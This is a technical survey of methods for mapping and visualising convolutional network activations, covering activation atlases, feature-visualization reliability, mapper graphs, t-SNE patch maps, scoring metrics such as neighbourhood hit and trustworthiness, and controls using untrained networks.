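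In mixed4c, sand and water appear in separate cells, and both support the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, a single image seems to combine them. Carter and colleagues interpret this as a new concept forming from old ones. They may be right, since a patch in mixed5b can include both sand and water, and a single vector can then represent the pair. But averaging could produce the same image. Suppose half the vectors in a cell are (10, 0), from patches of sand, and half are (0, 10), from patches of water. Their average is (5, 5), which resembles neither (the cosine with each is 0.71), and feature visualization will draw a mixture that no patch in the cell contains. Looking at the individual patches would show which explanation is correct.

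The size of the grid cells matters for the same reason. Carter and colleagues compare it to the width of the bars in a histogram and warn that a bad choice can hide important features in the averages. In some versions, they partly avoid the problem by making the grid finer as the viewer zooms in.

Using a clustering algorithm seems more principled than using a grid, since it averages vectors that are close in the representation space rather than on the page. Carter and colleagues tried k-means, spherical k-means and DBSCAN, but judged the resulting images "subjectively worse and less interpretable". Interpretability is a reasonable basis for choosing a display, and the grid also makes zooming simple. But choosing on this basis is a problem when the map is used as evidence about the network, because some clusters may have been hard to interpret because the layer groups patches in ways that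 people have no words for.

They also report other limits. They traced paths across the atlas along which the fruits multiply, a crowd grows, or water turns to beach and then to cliffs, but they drew these paths afterwards, on the flat layout, and do not know how the paths run in the original space. Similar features land in unrelated places on the atlases of different layers. When they compared the regions behind "fireboat" and "streetcar", they noted that they had cherry-picked the examples for brevity. They tested some of their readings by inserting small pictures into photographs to change the network's answer, which goes further than most studies of this kind.

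### How far to trust a synthetic image

An atlas is only as reliable as its feature visualizations. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined whether such images show how a network processes ordinary photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues first built networks that produce misleading feature visualizations. Feature visualizations look nothing like photographs, and a small classifier can tell the two apart with 99.49% accuracy. In one design, they used this classifier to make a unit respond to feathers in photographs but to donuts during visualization. When they did this for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, the network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they added filters that respond only to the unusually strong patterns that visualization produces, and not to photographs. All 512 units of one layer then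 had nearly the same visualization, and accuracy did not change.

The experiments point to an advantage of showing actual patches, though few researchers need to worry about a network built to fool them. The silent filters add nothing to the activations of any photograph, so a patch map of the altered layer would not change, whereas an atlas could become meaningless.

Their test on an ordinary network is more relevant. They made a feature visualization for each class unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, fed it back through the network, and compared its activations in every layer with those of photographs. On their scale, 1 means that the visualization is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to one another, and 0 means that it is only as similar to them as photographs of a different class are. Similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers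 and rose only in the last third.

This test used the same network as the published atlas but a different kind of image. Atlas images are optimized toward a vector in a hidden layer instead of a class unit, with an objective that gives more weight to direction, so they might do better. Anyone with an atlas can check this by taking an image made from a cell in mixed4c and comparing its activations in mixed3b with those of patches from that cell and from other cells.

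Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit. Suppose we know the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, and want to predict its activation on some other image. Guessing the midpoint every time is never wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

They showed that no rule can guarantee a better result than the midpoint, even if we know that the unit belongs to a neural network. For any rule and any unit, another possible unit has the same two extreme images, and on that unit the rule does at least as badly as the midpoint.

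The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees and doesn't show that visualizations of real trained units are usually misleading. Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualizations useful, but they advise using them to explore rather than to confirm, and always showing dataset samples too. They note that samples can also be manipulated. An atlas can follow this advice by printing a few real patches next to each synthetic image, which would also reveal cells that average dissimilar patches.

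### Graphs of clusters

Rathore and colleagues raise another objection to the atlas. It averages vectors that are close on the flat layout, but the layout distorts neighbourhoods, so some of the averages combine vectors that were not close in the original space. Their system, TopoAct, groups the vectors in the original space and draws the result as a network of linked clusters called a mapper graph.

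To build the graph, the program first computes a number for each activation vector, in this case its length. It divides the range of lengths into overlapping intervals and clusters the vectors within each interval by distance. Each cluster becomes a node of the graph. Because the intervals overlap, some vectors belong to clusters in two intervals, and the program draws a line between any two clusters that share a vector.

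Here is a small example with two filters and eight patches: A = (10, 10), B = (20, 20), C = (30, 20), D = (20, 30), E = (40, 20), F = (20, 40), G = (50, 20) and H = (20, 50). The clustering rule puts two vectors in the same cluster if they are less than 15 apart, or if a chain of other vectors connects them with every step shorter than 15.

| Interval of lengths | Patches in it | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
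| 13 to 38 | A, B, C, D | {A, B, C, D} |
| 28 to 53 | B, C, D, E, F | {B, C, D, E, F} |
| 43 to 68 | E, F, G, H | {E, G} and {F, H} |

The first two clusters share B, C and D, so a line connects them. The second shares E with one of the last two clusters and F with the other, so lines connect it to both. The graph is shaped like a Y. Patches in the stem activate both filters about equally, and patches in each branch activate one filter more than the other.

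Rathore and colleagues built such graphs for nine layers of InceptionV1, using 70 intervals and clustering with DBSCAN, which joins points in crowded regions and treats isolated points as outliers. In one branching of layer 4c, a node of 381 vectors split into a branch of animal legs and a branch of human faces. The most common classes in that node were rugby ball, Indian elephant and wig. In the photographs for these seemingly unrelated classes, the rugby players and elephants have both legs and faces in view, and the wigs appear with human faces. Other branchings separated birds from mammals, or the round shape of wheels from the tread of tyres. Some graphs contained loops, including one that ran through the fur, noses, ears and eyes of dogs and foxes.

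When they marked the leg and face vectors on t-SNE and UMAP layouts of the same layer, the points were scattered over the whole picture. They conclude that the flat layouts lose structure, and they may well be right. But DBSCAN joins vectors through chains, as in the example, and a branch is in turn a chain of clusters, so two patches on the same branch may have little in common. A method that preserves near neighbours would not be expected to place such patches together.

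Rathore and colleagues checked whether the branching was real by running principal component analysis on about 86,000 vectors from the surrounding part of the space. The leg and face vectors formed clusters separate from the rest. This supports the branching, but the check reused the vectors in which they had found it, so a test on new photographs would be stricter.

Mapper graphs also depend on several settings. Rathore and colleagues studied a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs of ten classes. In its last layer, they report a split between horses and deer from a graph with 40 intervals and 20% overlap, and a split between frogs and cats from a graph with 100 intervals and 40% overlap. A reader would want to know whether each split also appears with the other graph's settings.

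Purvine and colleagues applied the method to several layers of their ResNet-18, which distinguished the same ten classes. They built a graph for each layer and drew each node as a pie chart of class labels. In the last convolutional layer, a central region of mixed nodes divided into branches that each contained one class. This separation gradually faded towards earlier layers. They found similar branching in the last layers of a ResNet-18, two Inception networks and AlexNet, using photographs from ten ImageNet classes, but the evidence of fading comes only from the first network.

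The mixed centre is partly due to Euclidean distance, which tends to group weakly activating patches together. Nodes in the centre contain short vectors and those in the branches contain long ones. With a single distance cut-off, clustering can therefore merge two short vectors but separate two long ones, even if the angle between the vectors is the same in both pairs. But the choice of distance doesn't explain why the branches match the class labels.

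To measure the separation, Purvine and colleagues defined the purity of a node as $1/c$, where $c$ is the number of classes in it. Average purity rose with depth, which agrees with the pictures, but it stayed below 0.6 for every class even in the deepest layer. The measure is also crude, since a node with 99 cats and one dog has a purity of 0.5, the same as a node with 50 of each. Small nodes tend to have higher purity because a node with five patches can contain at most five classes, while one with thousands will easily contain all ten. If the nodes in later layers are smaller, purity will rise for that reason alone.

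In their survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) write that the earlier class separation Purvine and colleagues reported for object and background patches is "not evident from the experiments". The graphs also differ in more than the choice of patches. In the next-to-last layer, the DBSCAN cut-off was 4.22 for random patches, 8.50 for object patches and 8.19 for background patches. Purvine and colleagues derived each cut-off from the distances in that sample, and larger distances do call for a larger cut-off, but such different values make the pictures hard to compare by eye.

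### Arranging patches by a layer's input

*DeepEyes* (Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues, 2018) describes a program for inspecting a network while it trains. One of its displays, the Input Map, embeds patches from convolutional layers, but it arranges them by a layer's input activations rather than its output activations. At c4_1 in VGG-16, a patch's output vector has 512 numbers, while its input is a 3 × 3 block of positions in a layer with 256 channels, or 2304 numbers. Two patches can lie side by side on such a map and still get very different outputs from the layer.

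The input arrangement is useful because the program draws the outputs on top of it. The user picks a filter, and a circle on each patch shows how strongly that filter responds. A second view shows each patch's strongest response from any filter, so areas without large circles contain patches that the layer hardly detects. An ordinary patch map shows this less directly because it arranges patches by the responses themselves.

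For speed, DeepEyes uses a hierarchical relative of t-SNE called HSNE. It first displays a few hundred representative points, and the user selects some of them to see more of the sample. Each point is coloured by its photograph's class, and selecting a group of points displays their patches.

Pezzotti and colleagues mapped image patches in a small network for handwritten digits. The classes were completely mixed in the first convolutional layer and began to separate in the second. Patches that hardly activated any filter were blank background. Many filters in the first layer never responded and others responded to nearly everything, so the team halved that layer from 20 filters to 10 and cut a later fully connected layer from 500 to 100. After retraining, accuracy was still 98.2%. In an AlexNet that was being retrained to recognise styles of photography, the patches in one region of the fifth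 layer's map barely activated any filter. They came from images in the style "Geometric Composition", which have large areas of uniform colour. Filters for such images would have been of little use in the original training.

The digit experiment is unusual because reading the displays led to a testable prediction. If the filters had been useful, removing them would probably have lowered accuracy. But the experiment mainly confirms that the layers were too large, not that the map had grouped the patches correctly. Pezzotti and colleagues acknowledge that projection errors may affect the maps and suggest adding a way to check them.

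### Related drawings from 2025 and 2026

*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies similar drawings to the layers of UNI, a transformer for microscope images of tissue. A transformer is a network in which every part of the image can exchange information with every other part. For each layer, the figures put an activation atlas next to a map of the dominant tissue type in each cell of the atlas and a t-SNE map coloured by tissue type. Comparing the three makes it easier to notice a cell whose synthetic image looks convincing but whose patches come from several tissues. In pathology, "patch" usually means a tile that the network takes as its whole input, so these t-SNE maps are probably closer to maps of whole images than to patch maps.

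*From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) leaves each patch in its place in the photograph and uses colour to show similarity. The method standardises the activation vectors of a transformer, projects them onto their first three principal components, and displays the three values as red, green and blue. All images share the same components, so a colour means the same thing in every image. In one natural photograph, the sign of the first component roughly separated figure from background. The method would work equally well for a convolutional layer. It avoids the distortions of a flat layout, but two patches of the same colour are sure to be similar along only three of several hundred directions.

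*Visual Attention Exploration in Vision-Based Mamba Models* (2025) presents a tool that links the two views. It plots patches by their attention patterns, meaning how strongly each patch draws on the others, and marks the patches in a selected cluster on a grid of the image. In one example, patches from the same column of the image had similar patterns, which the user could only have guessed from the scatterplot alone. Convolutional networks need the same check, since zero padding can also make patches similar because of their position in the image.

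### A procedure for reading the regions

In most of these studies, the researchers chose which regions to show and described them while they could see the class names or filter images. People find a theme in almost any set of pictures, especially when they expect one. Someone who knows that a map comes from an early layer will look for textures, and someone who sees the label "sandbar" will look for sand. The following procedure is meant to limit this bias, and needs only a few hours and some colleagues.

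The first step is to choose regions at random. A program picks 30 random patches from the sample and collects the 40 nearest neighbours of each. It should find them using the activation vectors, since a t-SNE map preserves only some of these neighbours. Picking random patches gives each kind of patch a chance in proportion to how common it is, whereas picking random points on the map would favour whatever the layout has spread out. Anyone interested in rare kinds needs to draw them separately and should say so in the report.

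For each group, the program then prints half the patches, 20 of them, on a sheet. It adds ten decoy sheets, each with 20 patches drawn at random from the entire sample, and shuffles all the sheets. Readers see the sheets without the map, the layer name, the class labels or any feature visualizations. For each sheet, they write one sentence on what the patches share, or write "nothing". At least three people should do this separately. The decoys show how often these readers find themes in random patches. If they confidently describe four of the ten decoys, a confident description of a real region is much weaker evidence of a shared theme than it seems.

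Different readers will rarely use the same words, so their descriptions are hard to compare directly. A matching test works better. A new reader gets one description and five sheets, including the one it describes, and picks the best match. With 20 descriptions, guessing would get four right on average, and nine or more only about 1% of the time.

The other half of each group tests how well a description fits. The program mixes these 20 patches with 20 from elsewhere on the map, some of them from neighbouring regions. A reader who hasn't seen the original sheet then marks every patch that fits the description. If "animal fur" fits 18 of the 20 patches from the region and 3 of the others, it is a good description. If it fits 18 of the region's patches and 12 of the others, the region does contain fur, but so does much of the map nearby, and something else must distinguish the region.

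The readers see the class labels, the most active filters, and the position of each patch in its photograph only after writing their descriptions. They may then revise a description, as long as they keep the original next to it. Revising sometimes improves the description, as when Rathore and colleagues needed the photographs to make sense of rugby balls, elephants and wigs. If the patches in a group come from one edge of the frame, position may explain the group better than the readers' descriptions do.

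The published figure can still show the most striking regions, as long as the text gives the results for all 30, including those that nobody could describe. Others learn much more about a layer from "Readers agreed on 14 of 30 random regions" than from three well-chosen enlargements. The regions without a description are also worth re-examining, perhaps with the patches cropped to their centres, because the shared feature may be small or in the background, where no one thought to look.

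## Testing whether a grouping is real and learned

Even if several readers agree that one region of a patch map shows animal fur, t-SNE may have placed those patches together when they are far apart in the layer. Comparing the map with the distances in the layer checks for this. The group may also be real but unrelated to training, because patches of fur already resemble one another as pixels. Repeating the distance measurement on raw pixels and on a network with random weights tests whether training produced the group.

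### Scoring a map against its layer

Neighbourhood hit measures how well a set of labels agrees with the neighbours. It is the share of a patch's $k$ nearest neighbours, $N_k(i)$, that carry the patch's own label $c_i$, averaged over all $n$ patches:

$$\mathrm{NH}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{|\{j\in N_k(i):c_j=c_i\}|}{k}$$

Neighbour overlap needs no labels. It works as it did for comparing two distances, but here the two sets are a patch's $k$ nearest neighbours in the layer and its $k$ nearest on the map. Trustworthiness needs no labels either, but it also depends on how wrong the false neighbours are. Let $U_k(i)$ be the patches that are among the $k$ nearest to $i$ on the map but not in the layer, and let $r(i,j)$ be the rank of patch $j$ when we sort all patches by their distance from $i$ in the layer. Then

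$$T_k=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\in U_k(i)}\big(r(i,j)-k\big)$$

Take $k=6$ and a patch of fur with these six nearest neighbours on the map:

| Neighbour on the map | Rank in the layer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | fur |
| C | 3 | fur |
| D | 4 | grass |
| E | 8 | fur |
| F | 20 | fur |
| G | 500 | water |

Four of the patch's six nearest neighbours on the map are fur, so its hit there is 4/6, or 0.67. Three of the six (B, C and D) are also among its six nearest in the layer, so the overlap is 0.5. The other three, E, F and G, add 2, 14 and 494 to the sum for trustworthiness. The map left out the layer neighbours ranked 2, 5 and 6. If all three are fur, the hit in the layer is 5/6, or 0.83, and the grouping is stronger in the layer than it appears on the map.

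Trustworthiness is a lenient score, and even a random layout gets about 0.5. If all 50,000 patches in a sample were like this one, the score would be 0.998, although half of every patch's neighbours would be wrong. A score of 0.9 would mean that the average map neighbour ranks about 5000 places too low.

Neighbourhood hit has its own chance level. If the patches land at random, a patch has label $c$ with probability $p_c$, and so does each of its neighbours, so the expected hit is

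$$\sum_c p_c^2$$

For ten equally common classes, the chance level is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. For three labels with shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, it is 0.54, so a hit of 0.6 would be only slightly above chance. It is safer to report the hit for each label separately, with that label's share as the chance level.

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, computed the hit in each layer's own space, without t-SNE. They used 90,000 whole photographs from 300 ImageNet classes and the $k = 30$ nearest neighbours of each. In a ResNet with 152 layers, the hit was only 0.10 at layer 142, though still thirty times the chance level of 1/300, and then rose to 0.72 in the last few layers. The shape of this curve hardly changed with $k$ until they raised it to 300, the number of images in a class. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural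 networks* (2025) reports the same kind of curve for ten networks.

The values are harder to compare between studies. For the raw pixels of handwritten digits, Doimo and colleagues report a hit of about 0.78, while a study described below found 0.89 on a t-SNE map with $k=6$. Much of the gap probably comes from $k$, which Doimo and colleagues generally set to a tenth of the images per class. A larger $k$ includes more distant neighbours, which are more likely to belong to another class.

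Doimo and colleagues also found an extreme case of the blank-wall problem, in which a featureless patch becomes a neighbour of everything. At layer 34 of the same ResNet, one image was among the nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 others. The most frequent neighbours were mostly simple pictures, such as dots or blobs on a nearly uniform background. When a few such images fill most of the neighbour lists, the hit will be low whatever other structure the layer has, so a low hit in a middle layer is worth recomputing without them.

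### Repeating the map

A real group should stay together when t-SNE is run again. To test this, the analyst first fixes the group's members, for example as one patch and its 40 nearest neighbours in the layer, and gives them one label and all other patches another. The analyst then computes the members' neighbourhood hit on, say, fifteen maps, with five random starts at each of three perplexities. The starts need to be random here because maps that all begin from the same principal components may agree for that reason alone.

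If the members' hit rate stays near 0.8 on all fifteen maps, the group doesn't depend on one lucky layout. If it drops sharply at a perplexity of 100, that should be reported. Drawing a new set of photographs is a harder test than changing the seed, because a group can also depend on a few odd pictures.

Purvine and colleagues added random noise to every pixel of the photographs. Their graphs of clusters for the last convolutional layer changed little when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, but the classes separated less and less as the noise increased. The same test would work for a patch map, with neighbour overlap as the score.

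None of these repetitions can show that a group is well separated, which still takes the silhouette score from the activation vectors.

### Flagging single patches

*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) develops two scores for single points, which help a reader see which patches to distrust in a way that a score for the whole map can't. Both are computed by keeping the rest of the finished map fixed, changing one point's original vector, and working out where t-SNE would now put that point.

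In one demonstration, a point moved in a straight line from the centre of one group to the centre of an overlapping one. When it was between 47% and 48% of the way there, its position on the map jumped across the gap between the two clusters. A patch that is half fur and half grass could likewise land firmly inside one cluster, and the map would not show that a slightly different vector would have put it in the other.

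Liu and colleagues' perturbation score measures how far a point moves on the map after a moderate change to its vector. If a patch has a high score, its membership in a cluster is doubtful. Their singularity score measures how sensitive a point's position is to tiny changes. When high singularity scores are scattered all over the map, the perplexity is probably too low and has split real groups into false smaller ones. Liu and colleagues recommend raising the perplexity until the highest singularity scores stop falling steeply.

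The perturbation score was tested on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The map combined the network's features for CIFAR-10 images with those for texture photographs from another collection. Some of the textures ended up inside neat clusters of deer, trucks or cars. In three such clusters, the score ranked a stray texture above a genuine member about 75% of the time on average, compared with 70% for an existing outlier detector and 50% for guessing. The score is therefore useful for choosing which patches to inspect, but not accurate enough to determine whether a patch belongs in its cluster.

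Liu and colleagues also compared their scores with three earlier tools. DynamicViz redraws the map from resampled data and flags points whose distances to their neighbours vary, while EMBEDR and scDEED test whether the map preserves each point's neighbourhood better than chance. On an artificial rolled-up sheet that t-SNE had torn in two, only the perturbation score marked the tear without marking much else, though Liu and colleagues chose this test themselves.

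Even with shortcuts, the perturbation score took about half a second per point for 5000 images on a laptop, so with 50,000 patches it is better suited to the groups under discussion than to the whole sample. The score also assumes that changing one point barely moves the others. This held in tests where deleting a point from a sample of 5000 changed the layout by about 4%. It may fail for a blank patch that is a neighbour of every other patch, as when Bergam and colleagues made two groups vanish by adding a single point.

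### Maps before and after training

A group can pass all of these tests even if training played no part in forming it. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (*Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, 2017) mapped the same images before and after training. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10.

They trained two networks on each dataset, one with four fully connected hidden layers of 1000 units and the other with four convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. They took the activations of a fully connected layer for 2000 random test images and ran t-SNE on them with its default settings, so each point on the map represents a whole image. They then computed the neighbourhood hit on the map with $k=6$.

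| Dataset | What they mapped | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | raw pixels | 89.12% |
| MNIST | fully connected network, last hidden layer, untrained | 83.78% |
| MNIST | the same layer after training | 98.36% |
| SVHN | fully connected network, last hidden layer, untrained | 20.94% |
| SVHN | first hidden layer after training | 52.78% |
| SVHN | last hidden layer after training | 67% |
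| SVHN | convolutional network, last hidden layer, after training | 85.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional network, last hidden layer, after training | 53.43% |

The trained MNIST map alone doesn't show how much of the 98% is due to the network. The pixels alone give 89%, and four layers of random weights keep most of that. Training cut the share of wrong neighbours from about 11% in the pixels to under 2%.

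The result was quite different on SVHN, whose digits vary in colour, lighting and background. The untrained network got only 21%, where chance is a little above 10%. Training raised this to 67%, so most of the grouping by digit was learned. Two trained maps can therefore both show clear clusters for very different reasons, and the controls are needed to tell which reason applies.

The before-and-after figures come from the fully connected network, so they are only indirect evidence about convolutional layers and even less direct evidence about patches. Rauber and colleagues also warn that running t-SNE from a different starting point may not reproduce the outliers they discuss. They add that clear separation on a map implies that the classes are easy to tell apart, but poor separation doesn't imply that they are hard to tell apart. On CIFAR-10, for example, the convolutional network classified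 78.7% of the mapped images correctly, although the neighborhood hit was only 53%.

A hit rate also doesn't detect groupings that the labels leave out. In the trained SVHN maps, each digit formed two clusters, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and one of light digits on dark backgrounds (which led to an experiment with preprocessed images). The hit rate for digit labels would be the same if each digit formed a single cluster.

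### Why random weights keep neighbours together

A network with random weights still keeps some order among its inputs, because random weights don't favour any direction in the input. They scramble the coordinates but roughly preserve the distances. A unit with random weights $w$ turns the difference between two inputs $x$ and $y$ into $w\cdot(x-y)$, and the square of this is on average proportional to $\lVert x-y\rVert^2$. The square from one unit is a poor estimate of the distance, but the sum of the squares over 1000 units is typically within about 5% of the right value.

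The ReLU changes the distances in an orderly way. If a layer is wide, its weights are random draws from a Gaussian and its constants are zero, then two inputs at an angle $\theta$ produce outputs whose cosine is close to

$$\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

After one such layer, inputs 90° apart are about 71° apart, and inputs 30° apart are about 28° apart. After four, the angles are 47° and 24°. Near inputs stay nearer than far ones, but the difference shrinks, so the random weights can more easily change which inputs are nearest neighbours. This is probably why the untrained network scored 84% on MNIST and not 89%.

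Random filters in a convolutional layer respond alike to patches with similar pixels, and pooling makes the responses less sensitive to small shifts. Patches with the same brightness, colour or strong edge will therefore tend to be neighbours before any training. Yu and colleagues enlarged regions of oblique lines, arcs and fur at c4_1. The lines and arcs could well appear in an untrained VGG-16. The fur is harder to predict, and the cars and dog faces at c5_3 seem much less likely.

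### What random convolutional networks can do

The measured amount of class information that random convolutions keep varies greatly with the design. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) tested ImageNet networks whose first layers kept random weights while only the later layers were trained. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was near chance with three or more, though the paper adds that other layer sizes and starting weights might do much better.

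*Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022) trained a linear classifier on 4096 features from several untrained ResNet-18s. The classifier got 10.3% of ImageNet test images right, compared with 3.4% for a linear classifier on about 150,000 raw pixel values and 0.1% for chance. An untrained network can therefore make classes easier to separate than they are in the pixels, so a group that is clearer in a network's features than in the pixels hasn't necessarily been learned.

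In a random-network control for a patch map, every weight up to the mapped layer should be random, because training even some of the weights can raise accuracy a lot. In *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023), networks whose spatial filters stayed random throughout still reached high accuracy by learning how to combine the filters' outputs. *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018) got lower CIFAR-10 accuracies from random networks than the 53.2% and 74.8% reported in earlier papers, and suggests that those papers may have trained more than the final layer.

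Groups that look too meaningful to be accidental can also arise without training. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave an untrained AlexNet grey pictures of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. About 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded more strongly to faces than to the other pictures. The test did not correct for the number of units, so some of these would be flukes, but as a group the units also preferred faces in new sets of pictures. Training on ImageNet, which has no face class, left fewer such units and made them less selective. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes similar units for objects such as monitors and beds.

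Baek and colleagues then tested all 1000 ImageNet classes and found selective units for 39 of them. Classes whose images clustered more tightly in the layer had more of these units and tended to have simple shapes. A patch map depends on all the filters together, so a preference in 0.6% of the units may not be enough to form a visible group. Still, a cluster of faces or round flowers is weaker evidence of learning than a cluster of car doors.

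Agreement between networks doesn't prove that a grouping was learned, because untrained networks can also agree with each other. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 trained models with untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise. The untrained networks shared far more structure than expected by chance, presumably because they all processed the same images through similar kinds of layers, but this structure differed strongly from what the trained models shared. A test of whether a grouping is learned therefore has to compare trained and untrained networks on the same patches.

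### Labels that fit a patch

Neighbourhood hit requires labels, and a photograph's class is often the wrong label for a patch. Take a patch of grass from a photograph of a dog. Its nine nearest neighbours in the layer, in order, are grass from the same photograph (twice), grass behind a tractor, grass from the same photograph again, grass behind a cow, grass under a golf ball, grass from a photograph of another dog, grass behind another tractor, and sand under a camel. With $k=6$, the hit depends on how we count:

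| Labels | Neighbours allowed | Hit |
|---|---|---|
| class of the photograph | all | 3/6 |
| class of the photograph | other photographs only | 1/6 |
| surface shown in the patch | other photographs only | 5/6 |

The first count is too high because it includes matches between patches from the same photograph, and the count of 1/6 is too low for a sensible grouping. The program should drop patches from the same photograph before it picks the six nearest, so that every patch keeps the same $k$. When the sample contains several patches per photograph, a shuffled control should move labels between whole photographs, because shuffling them between single patches would make the results look more certain than they are.

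Class labels are less of a problem when the receptive field covers the entire image, as it does in the late layers that Purvine and colleagues studied. But they did not use an untrained network as a control, so part of the rise in class purity with depth could come from larger patches or the network's design rather than from training.

Several datasets have labels better suited to smaller patches. PASCAL-Part outlines parts such as heads, legs and wheels. ADE20K labels nearly every pixel with an object or a surface, including sky, grass and water, and also marks some parts. OpenSurfaces labels materials such as wood and fabric. In the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD), each photograph has a label such as "striped" or "woven", and the texture fills most of the frame, so the label can safely be applied to a patch. On DTD and other datasets, *Coloring Deep CNN Layers with Activation Hue Loss*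 (2023) classifies activation vectors from single positions by their nearest neighbours.

If the images have outlined and labeled parts and surfaces, a program can give each patch the label that covers the largest share of its central third, where the pixels have the most influence in deep layers. Patches in which no label covers half of that area are better left out, and the report of the map should include how many there were. Some labels are usually much more common than others, so the chance level needs particular care.

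### Setting up the controls

The pixel control should be as strong as possible. Raw pixels are a weak control, because moving a striped patch by half a stripe makes its pixels look like those of a different patch. A stronger control describes each patch with a short list of numbers, such as its average colour, contrast and edge strength in eight directions. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention*, tested how well networks match brain scans of the primary visual cortex (V1). In one analysis, a baseline of only brightness and contrast matched the scans better than every network, trained or untrained, in both datasets.

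Leutenegger also found that the choice of normalisation could determine whether the trained or the untrained network scored higher. In one dataset, the untrained network led by 0.116 on a measure of similarity to the brain data, but removing differences in overall response strength eliminated the lead (−0.009). Patch maps carry the same risk because, in an untrained layer with zero biases, doubling every pixel value doubles the activation vector, so Euclidean distance sorts patches largely by brightness and contrast. Trained and untrained layers should be compared under both standardised Euclidean distance and cosine distance, and a difference that appears under only one of them is doubtful.

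Image size and batch normalisation can also spoil the comparison. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) found an untrained network ahead of a trained one on images 224 pixels wide, but level with it at 32 pixels, the size used in training. The larger images put the trained network at a disadvantage, so the result doesn't show that random weights are better. Many newer networks, unlike the original VGG-16, also contain batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using averages collected during training. An untrained copy has no such averages, so its batch normalisation layers do nothing unless someone first runs images through the network to collect them.

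The control for a map of c4_1 is a VGG-16 with random weights. It is given the same patches at the same size, and its hits are computed with the same distance and $k$, again excluding neighbours from the same photograph. Five random networks are enough to show roughly how much the results vary. The main comparison should use hits computed from the layers' activations rather than from the t-SNE maps, because t-SNE may distort the trained and untrained layers by different amounts.

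Suppose fur makes up 5% of the patches, and its hit is 0.85 in the trained layer, 0.50 on average in the five untrained ones, and 0.40 with the list of colours and edges. The layer then groups fur much better than its design and the pixels can explain, so training is the likely reason. If the untrained networks had reached 0.83, the region of fur on the map would be just as real, but it would not be evidence that the network had learned anything about fur.

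## Comparing layers and networks

An analyst can compare a trained layer with an untrained one by their hit rates, which mean the same thing in both. Two t-SNE maps are much harder to compare, whether they show two layers, two networks or one layer at two stages of training. Rotating or mirroring a map leaves all its distances unchanged, so t-SNE's objective function has the same value for every orientation, and a new random start can put the same groups in different places. Dogs may therefore appear at the top left of one map and the bottom right of the next without any change between the layers. Hoyt and Owen expect the relative positions of overlapping clusters to be more stable than the position of a well-separated cluster.

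The patches of c5_3 in VGG-16 are also more than three times as wide as those of c4_1, so maps of these two layers have no patches in common. An analyst can still match patches by their centres. The receptive field of position $i$ is centred at pixel $8i+3.5$ in c4_1 and at pixel $16i+7.5$ in c5_3. Position $i$ in c5_3 therefore pairs with position $2i$ in c4_1, and their centres are four pixels apart horizontally and vertically. If the analyst samples such pairs, each point in one map has a counterpart in the other for nearly the same spot in the same photograph.

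### Lining up the maps

Hoyt and Owen used the simplest remedy, which is to run t-SNE with the same random seed and the same number of principal components at every layer. Each image then starts from the same place on every map, but the maps soon diverge because the distances between images differ from layer to layer. If the maps start from principal components instead, the seed hardly matters, but the sign of each component is arbitrary, so one map can be the mirror image of the other. Flipping the sign of any component that correlates negatively with its counterpart in the other layer prevents this.

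Rauber and colleagues considered rotating and shifting finished maps until they match as well as possible. They rejected this because small changes in the data can make t-SNE place whole clusters elsewhere, which no rotation can undo. They also tried starting each layer's map from the finished map of the layer before. This biases the series because each map has had more optimisation than the one before it. With 1000 steps per layer, the tenth map would have had 10,000 steps and could look tidier than the first even if the layers were equally well organised.

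In the end they computed one map of the first layer and used it as the starting point for every layer's map, including a second run for the first layer. They did this for the four hidden layers of a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, and drew a line tracing each image through the four maps. The clusters stayed in place, few images moved between them, and the clusters mainly became tighter in later layers. The shared starting point probably accounts for some of this stability, since groups that begin far apart on a t-SNE map seldom change places. Repeating the series from the last layer's map would show how much of the stability comes from the starting point.

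A joint map avoids the problem by embedding all the vectors at once. Rauber and colleagues did this for one layer at six stages of training, with 2000 images at each stage, or 12,000 points in total. The points from early in training ended up near the centre. This works because each component of the vectors comes from the same filter at every stage. It would not work for c4_1 and c5_3, although both have 512 filters, because the fortieth filter of one does not correspond to the fortieth filter of the other. The same is true of two networks trained from different random weights. A joint map is better suited to successive blocks of a ResNet, because the shortcuts carry each channel forward. Even then, a patch's nearest neighbours on the map may be the same patch at other stages, which leaves less room for other patches.

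Aligned UMAP is a compromise that computes a separate layout for each layer but penalises movement of points between layouts. *LayerFlow* (2025) used it on the layers of a language model and found that it placed many points near others that were not their neighbours in the original layer. In the first four layers, the layouts showed distinct clusters even though the vectors were all very similar. An analyst who uses Aligned UMAP therefore needs to score how well each layout matches its own layer.

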